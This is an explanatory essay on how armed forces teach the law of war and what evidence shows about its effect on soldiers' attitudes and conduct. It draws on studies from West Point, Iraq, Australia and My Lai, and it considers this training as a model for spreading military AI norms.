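# Training soldiers in the law of war as a model for spreading AI norms

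## What is law-of-war training, and why compare it with spreading AI norms?

In law-of-war training, armed forces teach their members the rules that limit how wars are fought. Lawyers also call these rules international humanitarian law (IHL) or the law of armed conflict. They range from the treatment of prisoners to the protection of museums, but three of them govern the moment of attack, and those are the rules a soldier is most likely to need at short notice.

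Distinction means an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking what the target is, choosing the weapon and time that will do the least harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

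Suppose a platoon is taking mortar fire from a yard beside a clinic. The mortar and its crew are lawful targets, but the clinic and its patients are not. The commander can ask for a large bomb, which would stop the mortar but probably bring the clinic's wall down on the people inside. The commander must judge whether stopping one mortar justifies that harm, and no table of numbers gives the answer. The commander must also consider whether a drone could first show who is in the building, or whether a smaller weapon would be enough. If the crew carries the mortar into the clinic, the building may lose its protection (as a rule only after a warning), but the patients keep theirs, and the commander must weigh the attack again. The three rules are quick to learn but much harder to apply under fire.

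### The duty to teach

The idea that states must teach these rules, and not only sign them, goes back at least to 1880, when the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, published *The Laws of War on Land*, now usually called the Oxford Manual. Governments had not ratified a declaration drafted at Brussels in 1874, but the jurists thought that opinion had matured since. The manual was not binding, and the jurists hoped that each state would turn it into national legislation. They warned in the preface that legislation would not be enough. Rulers also had to make the laws known, so that men called to arms would be "thoroughly impregnated" with their rights and duties. The jurists argued that clear rules would help armies too, by strengthening discipline and sparing belligerents "endless accusations".

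Some officers received instruction in the law of war before any Geneva treaty required it. The French law professor Antoine Pillet taught a course on the subject to the garrison at Grenoble in 1891 and 1892, then published the ten lectures as a book, according to Articles of War's *The 1892 Conferences on the Law of War published by Antoine Pillet* (2025).

The treaty duty to teach soldiers the law of war began with the Geneva Convention of 1906 on wounded and sick soldiers, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *International Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1907). Article 26 required governments to instruct their troops in the convention, especially medical staff and others it protected, and to make it known to the population. Under article 28, governments also undertook to seek penal laws against pillaging or ill-treating the wounded where their military codes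 were inadequate. Britain signed with a reservation against article 28 but not article 26, perhaps because teaching was easier to promise than legislation.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 state the duty in almost identical words, as *The Obligation to Disseminate International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains. It was published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose work led to the conventions. States must spread the text of the conventions as widely as possible, in peace and in war, and include its study in programmes of military "and, if possible, civil instruction". Military instruction is compulsory, but "if possible" qualifies civil instruction because some federal governments do not control their schools.

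Additional Protocol I of 1977, which deals with international armed conflicts, gave particular people roles in carrying out the duty to teach the law of war. Article 83 repeats the duty and adds that the authorities who apply the protocol must know its text fully. Article 82 requires states to have legal advisers available to advise commanders on the law and on how to teach it. Article 87 makes commanders responsible for ensuring that the troops under them know their obligations. A second protocol extends the duty to civil wars. The ICRC also considers the duty part of customary law, binding on every party to a conflict, including insurgents.

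These provisions rested on a theory that soldiers break the law because they do not know it. "One of the worst enemies of the Geneva Conventions is ignorance," the ICRC wrote in its 1952 commentary on the First Convention. During the drafting of Protocol I, an ICRC representative, Mr Martin, argued for legal advisers on the same ground. In remarks recorded in *Organization for Battle*, an article on the duties of military lawyers, he said there could be no doubt that many violations "arose from unfamiliarity with the rules involved". The ICRC's guidance on article 82 gives its aim as better knowledge of the law "and hence compliance" with it, which assumes that knowing the law leads soldiers to follow it.

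Teaching soldiers the law can prevent violations caused by ignorance. A conscript who has never learned what a red cross on a tent means may well shell the tent. But teaching can't prevent violations that have other causes, and Martin's "many" doesn't specify what share ignorance accounts for. *Towards Effective Military Training in International Humanitarian Law* (Stubbins Bates, 2015) treats the belief that teaching alone is enough as a past assumption that later scholarship has overturned. The ICRC itself now presses armies to build the law into doctrine, orders and discipline.

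The treaties also let governments decide how to train their soldiers. The diplomatic conference that adopted the two protocols invited states to organise their training "in a manner suited to national circumstances", and the general duty to teach sets no minimum hours, test or standard of success. A state can therefore fulfil that duty without anyone finding out whether the training worked.

### What the training consists of, and who gives it

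The nearest thing to a common syllabus among Western armies is NATO's standardization agreement on law-of-war training, in which members of the alliance agree to apply the same standard. NATO revised it in 2019. Jasutis and Mikova (2023) reproduce its outline in *Parameters of Effective Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, a handbook from the Geneva security-governance centre DCAF. All personnel take a basic course on the history and purpose of the law, its principles, the people and objects it protects, the protective emblems and the permitted weapons. Sergeants and other non-commissioned officers learn more about enforcement. Officers also study truces, occupation, the prevention of violations and the place of the law in planning. Pilots, medics, targeting staff and those who handle prisoners may also take specialised courses. The outline includes distinction and proportionality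 among the basic principles but has no separate heading for precautions.

Soldiers first learn the law of war as recruits. The US Army teaches every recruit a short list called the Soldier's Rules, then repeats it in units with an emphasis on detainees. It reserves lessons on planning operations and reporting violations for its schools for officers and sergeants. British soldiers periodically take a training package that includes a test, and Canada has a one-week course for officers and senior non-commissioned members.

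Law-of-war training doesn't take long. According to figures that the United States Institute of Peace published in 2009, and that Jasutis and Mikova reprint, soldiers receive 1 to 12 hours a year in Finland, 6 to 10 in Slovakia, 16 to 20 in Germany, and 21 hours (about three working days) or more in Albania, Canada and Turkey.

Some armies teach the law of war through other military training as well as in classrooms. Denmark teaches most of it this way, reasoning that soldiers otherwise experience it as something "alien" to their trade. Belgian units take a refresher before they deploy and practise the law in field exercises, together with their rules of engagement (the orders stating when and how troops may use force). Jasutis and Mikova favour this approach. They want exercise planners to put legal problems into ordinary combat training, so that a unit has to deal with them while it is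 also trying to win. They also want legal advisers to work beside operations staff every day and comment on real tactics and targets. The supply of lawyers limits how far armies can do this. Germany, for example, generally places its legal advisers at division headquarters or higher, far from individual platoons.

Most instructors come from the army's own ranks. In Germany, company-level commanders teach recruits, and law teachers with civil-servant status, most of them former legal advisers, teach at the central schools. Hoffman's *Training in International Humanitarian Law* describes several sources of outside help. Allied armies send military assistance teams, and the ICRC has used a multinational faculty of retired officers. At the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, Italy, serving military experts teach officers from around the world. Hoffman also knew of militaries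 that offered little or no training, and of a few that were unaware the law existed.

### The comparison with AI norms

Governments that want their forces to use artificial intelligence responsibly face a similar problem in putting principles into practice. Their principles cover matters such as human judgement, traceability, testing and accountability, and most are not legally binding. Governments need these principles to change what a major in a targeting cell does under pressure.

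In its strongest form, the comparison is that law-of-war training and efforts to spread AI norms both try to bring outside norms into armed forces, and both rely on schools, manuals and allies to do so. The general wording of a treaty or declaration has to become a lesson, then a paragraph in doctrine (an armed force's official written guidance on how it plans and fights), then a habit. NATO's standardization agreements set rules for teaching the law of war, as well as for air-to-air refuelling and interchangeable ammunition, and an alliance that wanted common rules for AI could use the same kind of agreement.

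Law-of-war norms and AI norms also apply to some of the same decisions. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as attacking a particular target, to a human who decides. An officer who receives a recommendation must still apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, so teaching AI norms partly means extending law-of-war training to a new kind of evidence. Jasutis and Mikova already list artificial intelligence and cyberwarfare among the subjects that law-of-war courses might add.

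The law of war has binding treaties, criminal penalties, a dedicated international organisation and more than a century of teaching behind it. If training with all that support has barely changed how soldiers behave in battle, a module on AI principles seems unlikely to do better by the same method. If the training has changed their behaviour, the conditions under which it did so are worth copying. This inference could still fail, mainly because engineers can build some AI norms into the equipment, which nobody can do with the duty to spare a prisoner. But it gives a stronger reason to study law-of-war training than a loose analogy would.

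### What would count as evidence

People who say that law-of-war training "works" may mean very different things by it. The evidence sorts itself into a ladder:

1. **People reached:** how many soldiers attended, and for how many hours.
2. **Knowledge:** whether they can state the rules and apply them to a test case.
3. **Attitudes:** whether they accept the rules as right, or at least as binding on them.
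4. **Self-reported conduct:** what they say that they and their units did.
5. **Recorded harm:** the killings, abuse and destruction that investigators, journalists or the forces themselves documented.

Armies can easily count attendance, but the treaties were meant to reduce harm. Success low on the ladder does not guarantee success higher up. Soldiers can sit through a lecture and retain nothing, or retain it and then leave the unit, which is one reason for repeating courses every year. They can also know a rule and reject it. A British Army test paper included a question designed to catch misunderstandings about reciprocity. A soldier who thinks the enemy's crimes cancel his own obligations may know every other rule. Soldiers who accept the rules may still break them out of fear or anger, or because a superior ordered it.

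Even when soldiers honestly report good conduct, harm may not have fallen, because it may have other causes, such as faulty intelligence about a target that an infantryman never saw. Recorded harm also doesn't prove lawbreaking. The rule of proportionality permits some civilian deaths, so a force can kill many people while obeying the law.

In their training handbook, Jasutis and Mikova cite a shorter scheme from a United Nations guide to human-rights training in companies. It separates outputs (courses held, people trained) from outcomes (changed behaviour) and impact (fewer violations over time). They judge that measures of impact would be too complex to administer, which helps explain why attendance figures are much easier to find than evidence about harm.

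Moving up the ladder also introduces biases. Selection effects arise when people who receive training already differ from those who don't in a way that affects the result. An army that asks for a course may have commanders who already care about restraint. Its soldiers would then have behaved better even without the course, so comparing them with untrained soldiers would overstate its effect. If trainers instead go first to the armies with the worst records, trained forces can look worse than untrained ones even where the training helped.

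Socially desirable answering is the tendency to give the answer that the questioner, or one's superiors, would approve of. Soldiers have more reason to do this than most people, since a frank answer about a beaten prisoner could lead to a court martial. Training can increase this bias because it teaches soldiers which answers are approved. Trained soldiers may then give more of the approved answers in a survey than untrained ones, even if nobody has changed their mind.

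A programme in Mali illustrates several of these difficulties at once. The organisation Beyond Peace gave soldiers a questionnaire in the first week and again in the tenth, which showed that their knowledge of the law of war and human rights had improved. The trainer also asked partners and observers about violations. They had reported them frequently before the course but reported no major ones after it. At a later refresher for one of the battalions, soldiers said that the training had changed how they behaved on operations and that they now got on better with local people.

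All of this evidence suggests that the programme helped, and it may well have. But Jasutis and Mikova, who report it, mention no untrained battalion for comparison, and a quieter posting could also explain the fall in violations. The soldiers who said their conduct had improved were attending a law-of-war course at the time, which may have influenced their answers.

The fall in reported violations is the most interesting part of the Malian result and the hardest to interpret. A violation is recorded only if somebody sees it and is willing to report it. Good training should make soldiers more willing, since it teaches the duty to report violations (which the British test paper also covered). A successful course could therefore raise the number of recorded violations, at least for a while, and nobody could tell from the count alone whether conduct had worsened or reporting had improved.

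## Does instruction change soldiers' attitudes and conduct?

Training can change what soldiers think about harming civilians, and in one American brigade in Iraq, soldiers admitted to less misconduct after a short course than before it. But there is little research, and almost none of it measures recorded harm. Researchers also use "training" to mean very different things, from an hour's discussion with a unit leader to four years at a military academy, so good results from one kind are weak evidence that another works.

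### What knowing the conventions is worth

If ignorance causes violations, people who know the rules should be less willing to accept violations by anyone. A 1999 survey allows a rough test of this. The ICRC and a polling firm interviewed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 people in each of eleven countries with recent or continuing wars, including Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia, Lebanon and Somalia. The respondents came from the general population, and some had taken up arms.

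Interviewers asked whether people had heard of the Geneva Conventions and, if so, what the conventions were about. About a quarter gave a roughly correct answer. Answers to twelve other questions about wartime abuses, such as attacking civilians along with combatants or torturing prisoners, were combined into a score for each person's tolerance of abuse. People who knew what the conventions were about scored 3 percentage points lower than people who did not, after adjustment for schooling, experience of war, country and several other differences. The gap was more than 5 points on the treatment of prisoners, but there was no reliable gap on the treatment of civilians.

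A plausible reason is that most people already believe soldiers should spare civilians, so they learn nothing new from a treaty rule that requires it. It is less obvious that a prisoner who was shooting at his captors an hour ago has a right to food and medical care. If so, law-of-war lessons may help most where the law differs from what recruits would have guessed.

Even the result on prisoners is modest, since over 30% of the people who knew about the conventions still accepted torture. Humane people may also be more likely to learn about the conventions, in which case the knowledge did nothing. There is some evidence against that. Veterans and people who had suffered wounds, torture or captivity were generally more tolerant of abuse, but the gap between those who knew about the conventions and those who didn't was about as large in these groups as among everyone else. Still, we can't tell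 from the survey how a course would affect someone who hadn't chosen to learn.

### Four years at West Point

The US Army offers a better comparison because it trains officers in several ways. The US Military Academy at West Point takes four years, the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts three months. All three teach the same law and Army values, but West Point spends more hours on them.

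Andrew Bell, a political scientist who works for the ICRC, surveyed 1,126 trainees in these programmes, some at the beginning and others at the end. His questions centred on what he calls the "combatant's trilemma", in which a unit that wants to defeat the enemy, protect itself and protect civilians can usually manage only two of the three. Ratner illustrates this in *How to Train Your Dragoon* with an enemy outpost beside a family's house. An airstrike destroys the outpost at no risk to the unit, but may kill the family. Soldiers who storm the outpost on foot can spare the family, but at some risk to themselves. If the unit does nothing, everyone is safe but the outpost remains.

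Trainees in ROTC, Officer Candidate School and West Point answered a question about whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. New trainees in all three were ambivalent or put their unit first. Those finishing ROTC or Officer Candidate School gave much the same answers as beginners. West Point seniors had shifted substantially and, on average, put civilians ahead of their unit's safety.

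Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, compared cadets at West Point and in ROTC with students from twelve civilian universities. He asked whether it is justifiable to kill a civilian intentionally if the mission requires it, or if doing so would save a soldier's life. First-year cadets tended to reject killing for the mission, and seniors in both programmes rejected it more firmly, with the larger shift at West Point. First-year cadets leaned towards accepting killing to save a soldier, as did ROTC seniors, but West Point seniors leaned against it. The civilian students' views on these questions stayed about the same through university.

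The law answers the two questions about intentional killing. The rule of distinction forbids both killings, even to save a comrade. Some cadets may have imagined a civilian who was helping the enemy, which would complicate the legal answer. But taken at face value, the responses show that ROTC cadets about to become officers leaned towards accepting a war crime, even after a programme that teaches the law. The question about risking the unit is harder because the treaties don't specify how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians, so a cadet who knows the law could answer either way.

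Bell finds the ROTC results somewhat encouraging. Even a little training made cadets more protective of civilians when only the mission was at stake. It didn't when protecting civilians meant losing a comrade's life, which is probably the harder case for most soldiers. The ICRC report on his research also stresses how strongly concern for one's own troops works against restraint. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets in twelve ROTC battalions and found that views on protecting civilians also differed by party, and that training removed only part of the difference.

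It is less clear which part of West Point changed the cadets. In his summary for the ICRC, Bell classes the academy's law-of-war training as "high-intensity" because of its hours, but he uses the term for a combination of humanitarian law, military law and ethics. Bell attributes the change to socialization, the process by which members of a group come to accept its norms, which is far more intense at a residential academy than in a part-time programme. The extra law classes do not seem to account for the change. Graduates he interviewed particularly credited ethics simulations, discussions of leadership problems and time spent with combat veterans.

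An army that copied only the lectures might therefore gain very little, and copying the rest would be expensive. In 2025 dollars, a West Point education cost an estimated $617,000 in 2003, and an ROTC education cost an estimated $217,000 in 2018. Ratner points out that the largest change in attitudes came from the Army's most intense and costly programme for young officers.

### Does West Point attract different people?

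Students choose to apply to West Point, and those who want four years of military life may already differ from those who prefer to fit military training around an ordinary degree. The gap among seniors could therefore reflect who enrolled rather than the academy's effect on them.

Bell found no statistically significant difference between first-year West Point and ROTC cadets on any of the questions, and their backgrounds were similar. (By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty.) The similarity between the groups suggests that West Point did not simply attract people who cared more about civilians. The comparison with civilian students also makes it unlikely that maturing alone explains the cadets' attitudes.

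Selection could still work in ways that a survey of newcomers can't detect. West Point may attract people who are readier to absorb an institution's values, whatever those are. Cadets who dislike the academy's values may leave, so that only the more willing ones remain to be surveyed in their final year. Bell also questioned different people at each stage, so his seniors may have arrived with different views from his first-years. Following the same cadets for four years, including those who left, would deal with dropouts and differences between year groups, but it wouldn't rule out the possibility that West Point attracts more receptive people.

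Self-selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the two groups were so alike at the start, but it may well explain some of it. Socially desirable answering may explain some more, since seniors have had four years to learn the approved answers.

### What veterans remembered of their leaders

A cadet's views affect how civilians are treated only if the cadet still holds them on deployment. Bell therefore asked Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan how much the officers who had led them emphasised enforcing the law of war, protecting civilians, ethical values, and enforcing other military rules. Veterans reported that West Point graduates emphasised the first three more than officers from ROTC and Officer Candidate School did, and other military rules about as much.

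Only the result on enforcing the law of war was statistically significant. Bell says in a footnote that the differences he expected on values and on protecting civilians missed the usual threshold because of the sample size. Scores on other rules were about equal, which suggests that veterans weren't just rating West Point graduates higher on everything. But this is weak evidence, because the sample was also too small to rule out a difference on other rules.

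Selection is a bigger worry here than among the cadets. No one measured what these officers believed before their training, and the Army may have given West Point graduates different jobs and postings than other officers. The veterans were also recalling events from years earlier.

Bell also asked veterans whether a leader had told their unit that protecting civilians was right, or was part of being an American soldier, and whether the unit had in fact given priority to protecting civilians. The two answers were very strongly correlated, even after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat, time under fire and the year of deployment. But each veteran supplied both answers, and someone who is proud of his old platoon will tend to speak well of both its lieutenant and its conduct, while someone with bad memories will tend to criticize both. Whether a unit gave priority to civilians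 is also a matter of opinion, and Iraqis living near its base might have disagreed with the veterans.

Bell therefore argues that intensive training produces officers who insist on restraint, and that such officers have more restrained units. His evidence for these two claims comes from separate comparisons. Terry and McQuinn report a more direct link in *The Roots of Restraint in War*. American units in Iraq and Afghanistan, they write, were less violent towards civilians if their officers had received more intensive training, even after accounting for the officers' combat ability. That claim rests on a 2017 conference paper by Bell, so it deserves less weight than it would if other researchers had checked it.

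Surveys of narrow groups also attract impostors. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2023) hired a well-known market research firm to recruit a specialised group, and over 81% of respondents seemed to have misrepresented their credentials to take part and be paid. This is a good reason to ask how any survey of former soldiers found its respondents, though it is not evidence that Bell's veterans were impostors.

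### Teaching methods in Australia and the Philippines

Bell also surveyed 409 serving soldiers in the Australian Army and 1,030 in the Philippine Army for the ICRC's 2018 study, *The Roots of Restraint in War*. In both armies, soldiers with more law-of-war training were more inclined towards restraint. This is only a correlation, and Kaplan and Bell acknowledge in *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* that the wider study did not fully control for other differences between forces and conflicts. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Joyce (2022) found in *Soldiers' Dilemma* that Liberian soldiers with more American training were the most likely to put loyalty first when two norms conflicted.

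The surveys are more useful on how to teach. According to Terry and McQuinn, a mixture of briefings, classroom discussion, case studies and field exercises worked better than any one method. Soldiers in both armies wanted instructors with operational experience, who could describe a dilemma they had faced and how they handled it. They generally rated teaching by military legal officers poorly, whom they saw as generalists from higher headquarters with no combat experience. But junior Philippine soldiers rated the ICRC's civilian lawyers highly, so instructors can apparently earn respect through expertise as well as through combat.

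In an exercise at Australia's Royal Military College, instructors kept cadets short of food and sleep for a week, then tried to draw them into simulated acts that were unethical or illegal. Many went along. The cadets were shocked by their own behaviour when the instructors later played anonymised recordings to the class. They said the exercise had taught them more than anything else about the need to settle their principles before a battle. The college has since built its ethics training around this kind of pressure, and Terry and McQuinn report that cadets' acceptance of restraint rose significantly. An ordinary classroom test would not have revealed the problem, since the cadets presumably knew the right answers when they were rested and fed.

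Bell also ran an experiment within the surveys, asking soldiers to advise a commander on whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where the attack would probably kill civilians. Some soldiers were told nothing more. Others read that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, that most of their comrades thought it unethical, or both. Among Australian officers, the two objections together reduced support for the attack the most. Enlisted soldiers responded less than officers to either objection. In a related test, Bell set the share of comrades who objected at 25%, 50% or 75%, and found that increases beyond half had progressively less effect. Terry and McQuinn conclude that trainers may not need to convince everyone in a unit.

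This design is much less open to selection effects, because soldiers answered different versions of the same question. But it measures the effect of hearing an objection just before a hypothetical decision, so it is better evidence for having a lawyer in the operations room than for lectures. It also suggests that officers who would rather not be taught by a legal officer may still listen to one who tells them an attack is illegal.

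Soldiers elsewhere also prefer discussion. In October 2001 the legal staff of the US Army's Command and General Staff College sent a questionnaire to 401 officers, nearly all of them newly promoted majors, and 188 replied. Of those, 82% had been taught with slide presentations, but only 28% thought slides effective, while 78% approved of discussions and seminars for teaching officers and senior sergeants. Only 56% had ever had law-of-war training of that kind, so at least a fifth were recommending something they hadn't tried, and their answers may reflect dissatisfaction with slides more than the merits of seminars.

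Stronger evidence for teaching through discussion comes from Switzerland, where researchers tested a course for 46 officers against a comparison group of 86. For five days, six hours a day, the officers worked through moral dilemmas from real Swiss missions, first alone and then in small groups that had to agree on an answer. Independent raters judged that the officers' written reasoning had improved by the end. When 20 of the officers took another test six months later, their scores had fallen but were still higher than before the course. The researchers did not measure how the officers behaved on operations.

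Longer military education doesn't always help. The moral reasoning of 132 senior students at the US National Defense University did not change over a semester. Among 55 newly enlisted US Marines in a martial-arts programme that includes lessons on values, willingness to act unethically rose over six weeks. The Marines were also doing other training, so the programme may not have caused the rise, but the result is a reason not to assume that ethics lessons can do no harm.

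Prescott (2021), in *Empirical Assessment in IHL Education and Training*, reviews two decades of attempts to measure and improve law-of-war training. He argues for training that appeals to soldiers' own professional values and builds their moral reasoning, with their leaders setting the example. The Australian, Philippine and Swiss findings all fit that advice. But most of these findings concern what soldiers prefer, believe or can write down, so armies that adopt the advice should not expect to know in advance how much it will change soldiers' conduct on patrol.

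### A short course in Iraq

The main evidence on conduct comes from Iraq. After a patrol of US Marines killed 24 civilians at Haditha in November 2005, the American commander in Iraq asked for questions on battlefield ethics to be added to the Army's regular mental health survey. Of the 1,320 soldiers surveyed in 2006, 13% said they had damaged or destroyed private property when it wasn't necessary, and 6% said they had needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 44% said they would report a member of their own unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The next year's survey, of 2,195 soldiers, produced nearly the same figures.

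The general commanding one division then ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. A team led by the division psychiatrist, with a lawyer, a doctor, a personnel officer and a chaplain, built a session of 60 to 90 minutes around short clips from war films. A clip from *Platoon* shows soldiers searching a village just after a serious fight, and one from *Black Hawk Down* raises the question of whether a child is a combatant. Senior leaders taught the session to the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the newest private (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*). Each leader had a script, but the division encouraged them to bring in problems their unit was facing.

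Warner and colleagues evaluated the course in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers on a fifteen-month tour. Their baseline was 397 soldiers from the brigade who had answered the mental health survey in August 2007, three or four months into the tour. The training took place between December 2007 and January 2008. Three to four months later, the team invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers to fill in an anonymous questionnaire, and 421 did. Both groups reported on a period of about three months.

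| What soldiers reported doing or seeing at least once | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 29.7% | 20.7% | 0.004 |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed private property | 13.6% | 5.0% | below 0.0001 |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant | 6.1% | 3.3% | 0.093 |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | 0.0007 |
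| Stopped a unit member from mistreating a non-combatant | 5.0% | 2.9% | 0.152 |
| Unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | 0.261 |
| Unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.724 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. A p-value below 0.05 is usually called statistically significant.

The share of soldiers who admitted to needless property damage fell from about one in seven before the course (54 of 397) to one in twenty afterwards (21 of 421). That is a drop of 8.6 percentage points, or about 63% in relative terms. Allowing only for sampling error, the true drop could be anywhere from about 5 to 13 points.

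The evidence is weaker for more serious conduct. Reports of hitting and kicking fell by nearly half, but so few soldiers admitted to it (24 in the first wave and 14 in the second) that chance could plausibly account for the difference. Reports of ignoring the rules of engagement hardly changed. These results don't show that the course failed, because a survey with about 400 people in each wave can easily miss a real improvement in something that one soldier in sixteen admits to. But the clearest success concerned property and insults, and the questionnaire had no question about unlawfully killing a civilian.

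The number of soldiers who had stopped a comrade from mistreating someone fell from 20 before the course to 12 afterwards, possibly because there was less mistreatment to stop. The number who had seen mistreatment fell from 34 to 12.

Attitudes changed more. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant rose from 41.6% to 64.4%, so more than a third of the newly trained brigade still did not say they would report this. Support for torture to save a soldier's life fell from 38.8% to 27.3%.

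Some of that reluctance is probably about informing on friends. Canadian surveys of troops in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010 drew 2,512 responses. Depending on the task force, 73% to 92% said they might or would report the mistreatment of non-combatants, while 85% to 97% said they might or would step in to stop it. These percentages aren't comparable with the American ones because the Canadian wording was softer. But the higher figures for stepping in suggest that trainers might get further by teaching soldiers to intervene than by asking them to inform.

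### Could something else explain the improvement?

Every soldier in the brigade was supposed to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Because the questionnaires were anonymous, Warner and colleagues couldn't track individuals and had to compare two different sets of soldiers. They acknowledge both limits, as well as their reliance on soldiers' own reports.

The two sets of soldiers were reasonably alike, with no significant differences in age, rank, sex or previous deployments. The brigade had also begun close to the average for Iraq, so the general probably had not picked an unusually bad unit that was bound to improve anyway.

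Refusals can't easily explain the result either. Of the 500 soldiers chosen for the second survey, 79 declined, and they might have been the ones with the most to hide. But for the property damage rate to return to 13.6% of all 500, 47 of those 79 would have to have damaged property. That is nearly six in ten, which seems too many.

Dishonest answers are harder to rule out. Warner and colleagues reply that both surveys were anonymous and used the same questions, and that the second came three months after the course, so any tendency to give approved answers should have been about the same each time. But anonymity only removes the fear of punishment, and by the second survey soldiers had heard the approved answers from their own sergeants. The questions also let soldiers decide what counted as "necessary", and a course about excessive force could change how they used the word. Soldiers also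 reported seeing less mistreatment by others, which is more reassuring because reporting what others did is less embarrassing than admitting to one's own mistreatment of people.

The study's defence is strongest against the objection that soldiers behaved better because they had been in Iraq longer. An analysis of everyone in the 2007 mental health survey found that soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more unethical behaviour and were less willing to report a comrade. If the brigade had followed that pattern, it would have become worse by the second survey, ten to twelve months into its tour, but it improved.

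This reply works against the idea that soldiers mellow with time, but it is weaker against the possibility that the fighting eased, which matters because combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the brigade. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of exposure went with about 7% higher odds of mistreating civilians or their property. Post-traumatic stress, which some people had blamed, made no significant difference once the team allowed for combat. The share of soldiers who had been attacked or ambushed since the tour began was 50% in the first survey and 51% in the second, many months later, while the share who had cleared or searched buildings was 28% and then 27%. Both figures should probably have climbed if the early pace had continued.

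Those numbers could mean that the second half of the tour was quieter, which would have reduced misconduct without any training. They could also mean that the same soldiers repeatedly went out and came under attack while the rest stayed on base. Some kinds of exposure did increase, such as firing a weapon, which rose from 19% to 26%. Knowing how much combat soldiers had seen in the last three months alone would settle which explanation is right, but the survey doesn't show this.

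The course probably did some good. The improvement in property damage was large, it came with changes in almost everything else the team measured, and it ran against the usual trend. But no one knows how much of the improvement was due to the course, or why the course worked. Warner and colleagues doubt that the film clips mattered much and credit leaders who talked with their own soldiers about what they expected. That is plausible, but they tested only the course as a whole. The course taught soldiers something about the law, but it also showed them that their superiors were watching, since their general, colonel and sergeant had all spent an hour on the subject.

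### The missing repeat

Warner and colleagues knew of no other systematic evaluation of this kind when they published in 2011. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a proper repeat, even though the session took at most 90 minutes and needed little more than a disc and a script. In 2021, Ukraine's armed forces began rebuilding their law-of-war teaching around soldiers' combat experience, which would have been a good opportunity to repeat the evaluation.

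A randomised trial may be possible in a war zone, although the American team considered it impossible. An army might be unable to deny some soldiers the training altogether, but a division can't teach everyone on the same day. It could draw lots to decide which companies go first, train the rest three months later, and survey both groups while the second is still waiting. Both groups would then be in the same phase of the war. Where an army also keeps complaints and compensation claims from local residents, researchers could compare those between the two groups instead of relying only on what soldiers say about themselves.

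## Why do trained forces still commit abuses?

Soldiers in the American brigade in Iraq reported behaving better after a short course. Yet armies that teach the law of war have killed prisoners, beaten detainees to death and massacred villagers. An army may never have taught the relevant rule, or may have taught it so hastily that nobody remembered it. Soldiers may also have known the rule and broken it because their unit expected them to or their superiors rewarded them for it.

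Official inquiries are the best record of abuses by trained forces, but they start only after something has gone wrong, so they can't show how many units with the same training behaved well. Their most useful evidence comes from comparing soldiers who had similar training but acted differently.

### My Lai and the one-hour lesson

On 16 March 1968, Company C, an American infantry unit, flew by helicopter into Son My, a South Vietnamese village that included a hamlet marked on US maps as My Lai (4). The men expected to fight an enemy battalion. They found almost only civilians, and killed them. A platoon from another unit, Company B, killed more people in a nearby hamlet. According to the official findings, reproduced on the website Famous Trials, the dead numbered at least 175 and possibly more than 400.

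Lieutenant General William Peers investigated the My Lai massacre for the Department of the Army (1970). Officially, the soldiers had received regular instruction in the law of war. *The Peers Commission Report*, a book edition of the findings, describes an hour on the Geneva Conventions in basic training, a yearly refresher from a legal officer, and pocket cards on arrival in Vietnam with titles such as "The Enemy in Your Hands".

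The training was worse in practice. The brigade had to replace more than 1,300 men before it left Hawaii, and it cut its training schedule from eight weeks to four. Over half of Company C was newly assigned. Witnesses remembered a routine lesson on prisoners that taught the five S's (search, silence, segregate, speed and safeguard) and covered little about civilians or reporting war crimes. The company's further training in Vietnam apparently didn't cover the treatment of civilians.

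According to the division's own records, 7,700 replacements received instruction in the Geneva Conventions between December 1967 and March 1968. But in July 1968 an Army inspector listed the lack of such instruction as a deficiency. The lessons may have stopped by then, or they may have been too superficial for the inspector to count, but the attendance figure alone would have been reassuring.

Peers concluded that many soldiers in the brigade had inadequate training in the conventions, in how to respond to a plainly illegal order and in how to report a crime. He thought these gaps contributed significantly to the massacre, but he put the main blame on the orders. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who commanded the operation, illegally told his men to burn houses and kill livestock. Captain Ernest Medina gave Company C the impression that only the enemy would be in the village, and told the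 men they could avenge comrades lost to mines and booby traps. Peers found no specific order to kill civilians, but neither officer's orders distinguished civilians from fighters. Some of the men had already raped and possibly murdered Vietnamese people on earlier operations, with no apparent punishment.

Poor training can't fully explain My Lai, because so many other units were also poorly trained. Colonel Jared Schopper's *Lessons from My Lai* (1973), an essay for the Army War College, points out that Company C had passed its Army training test and that Peers had found little to distinguish its men from those of other rifle companies. Hundreds of similar companies fought in Vietnam, and no other case that reached the courts had nearly as many victims.

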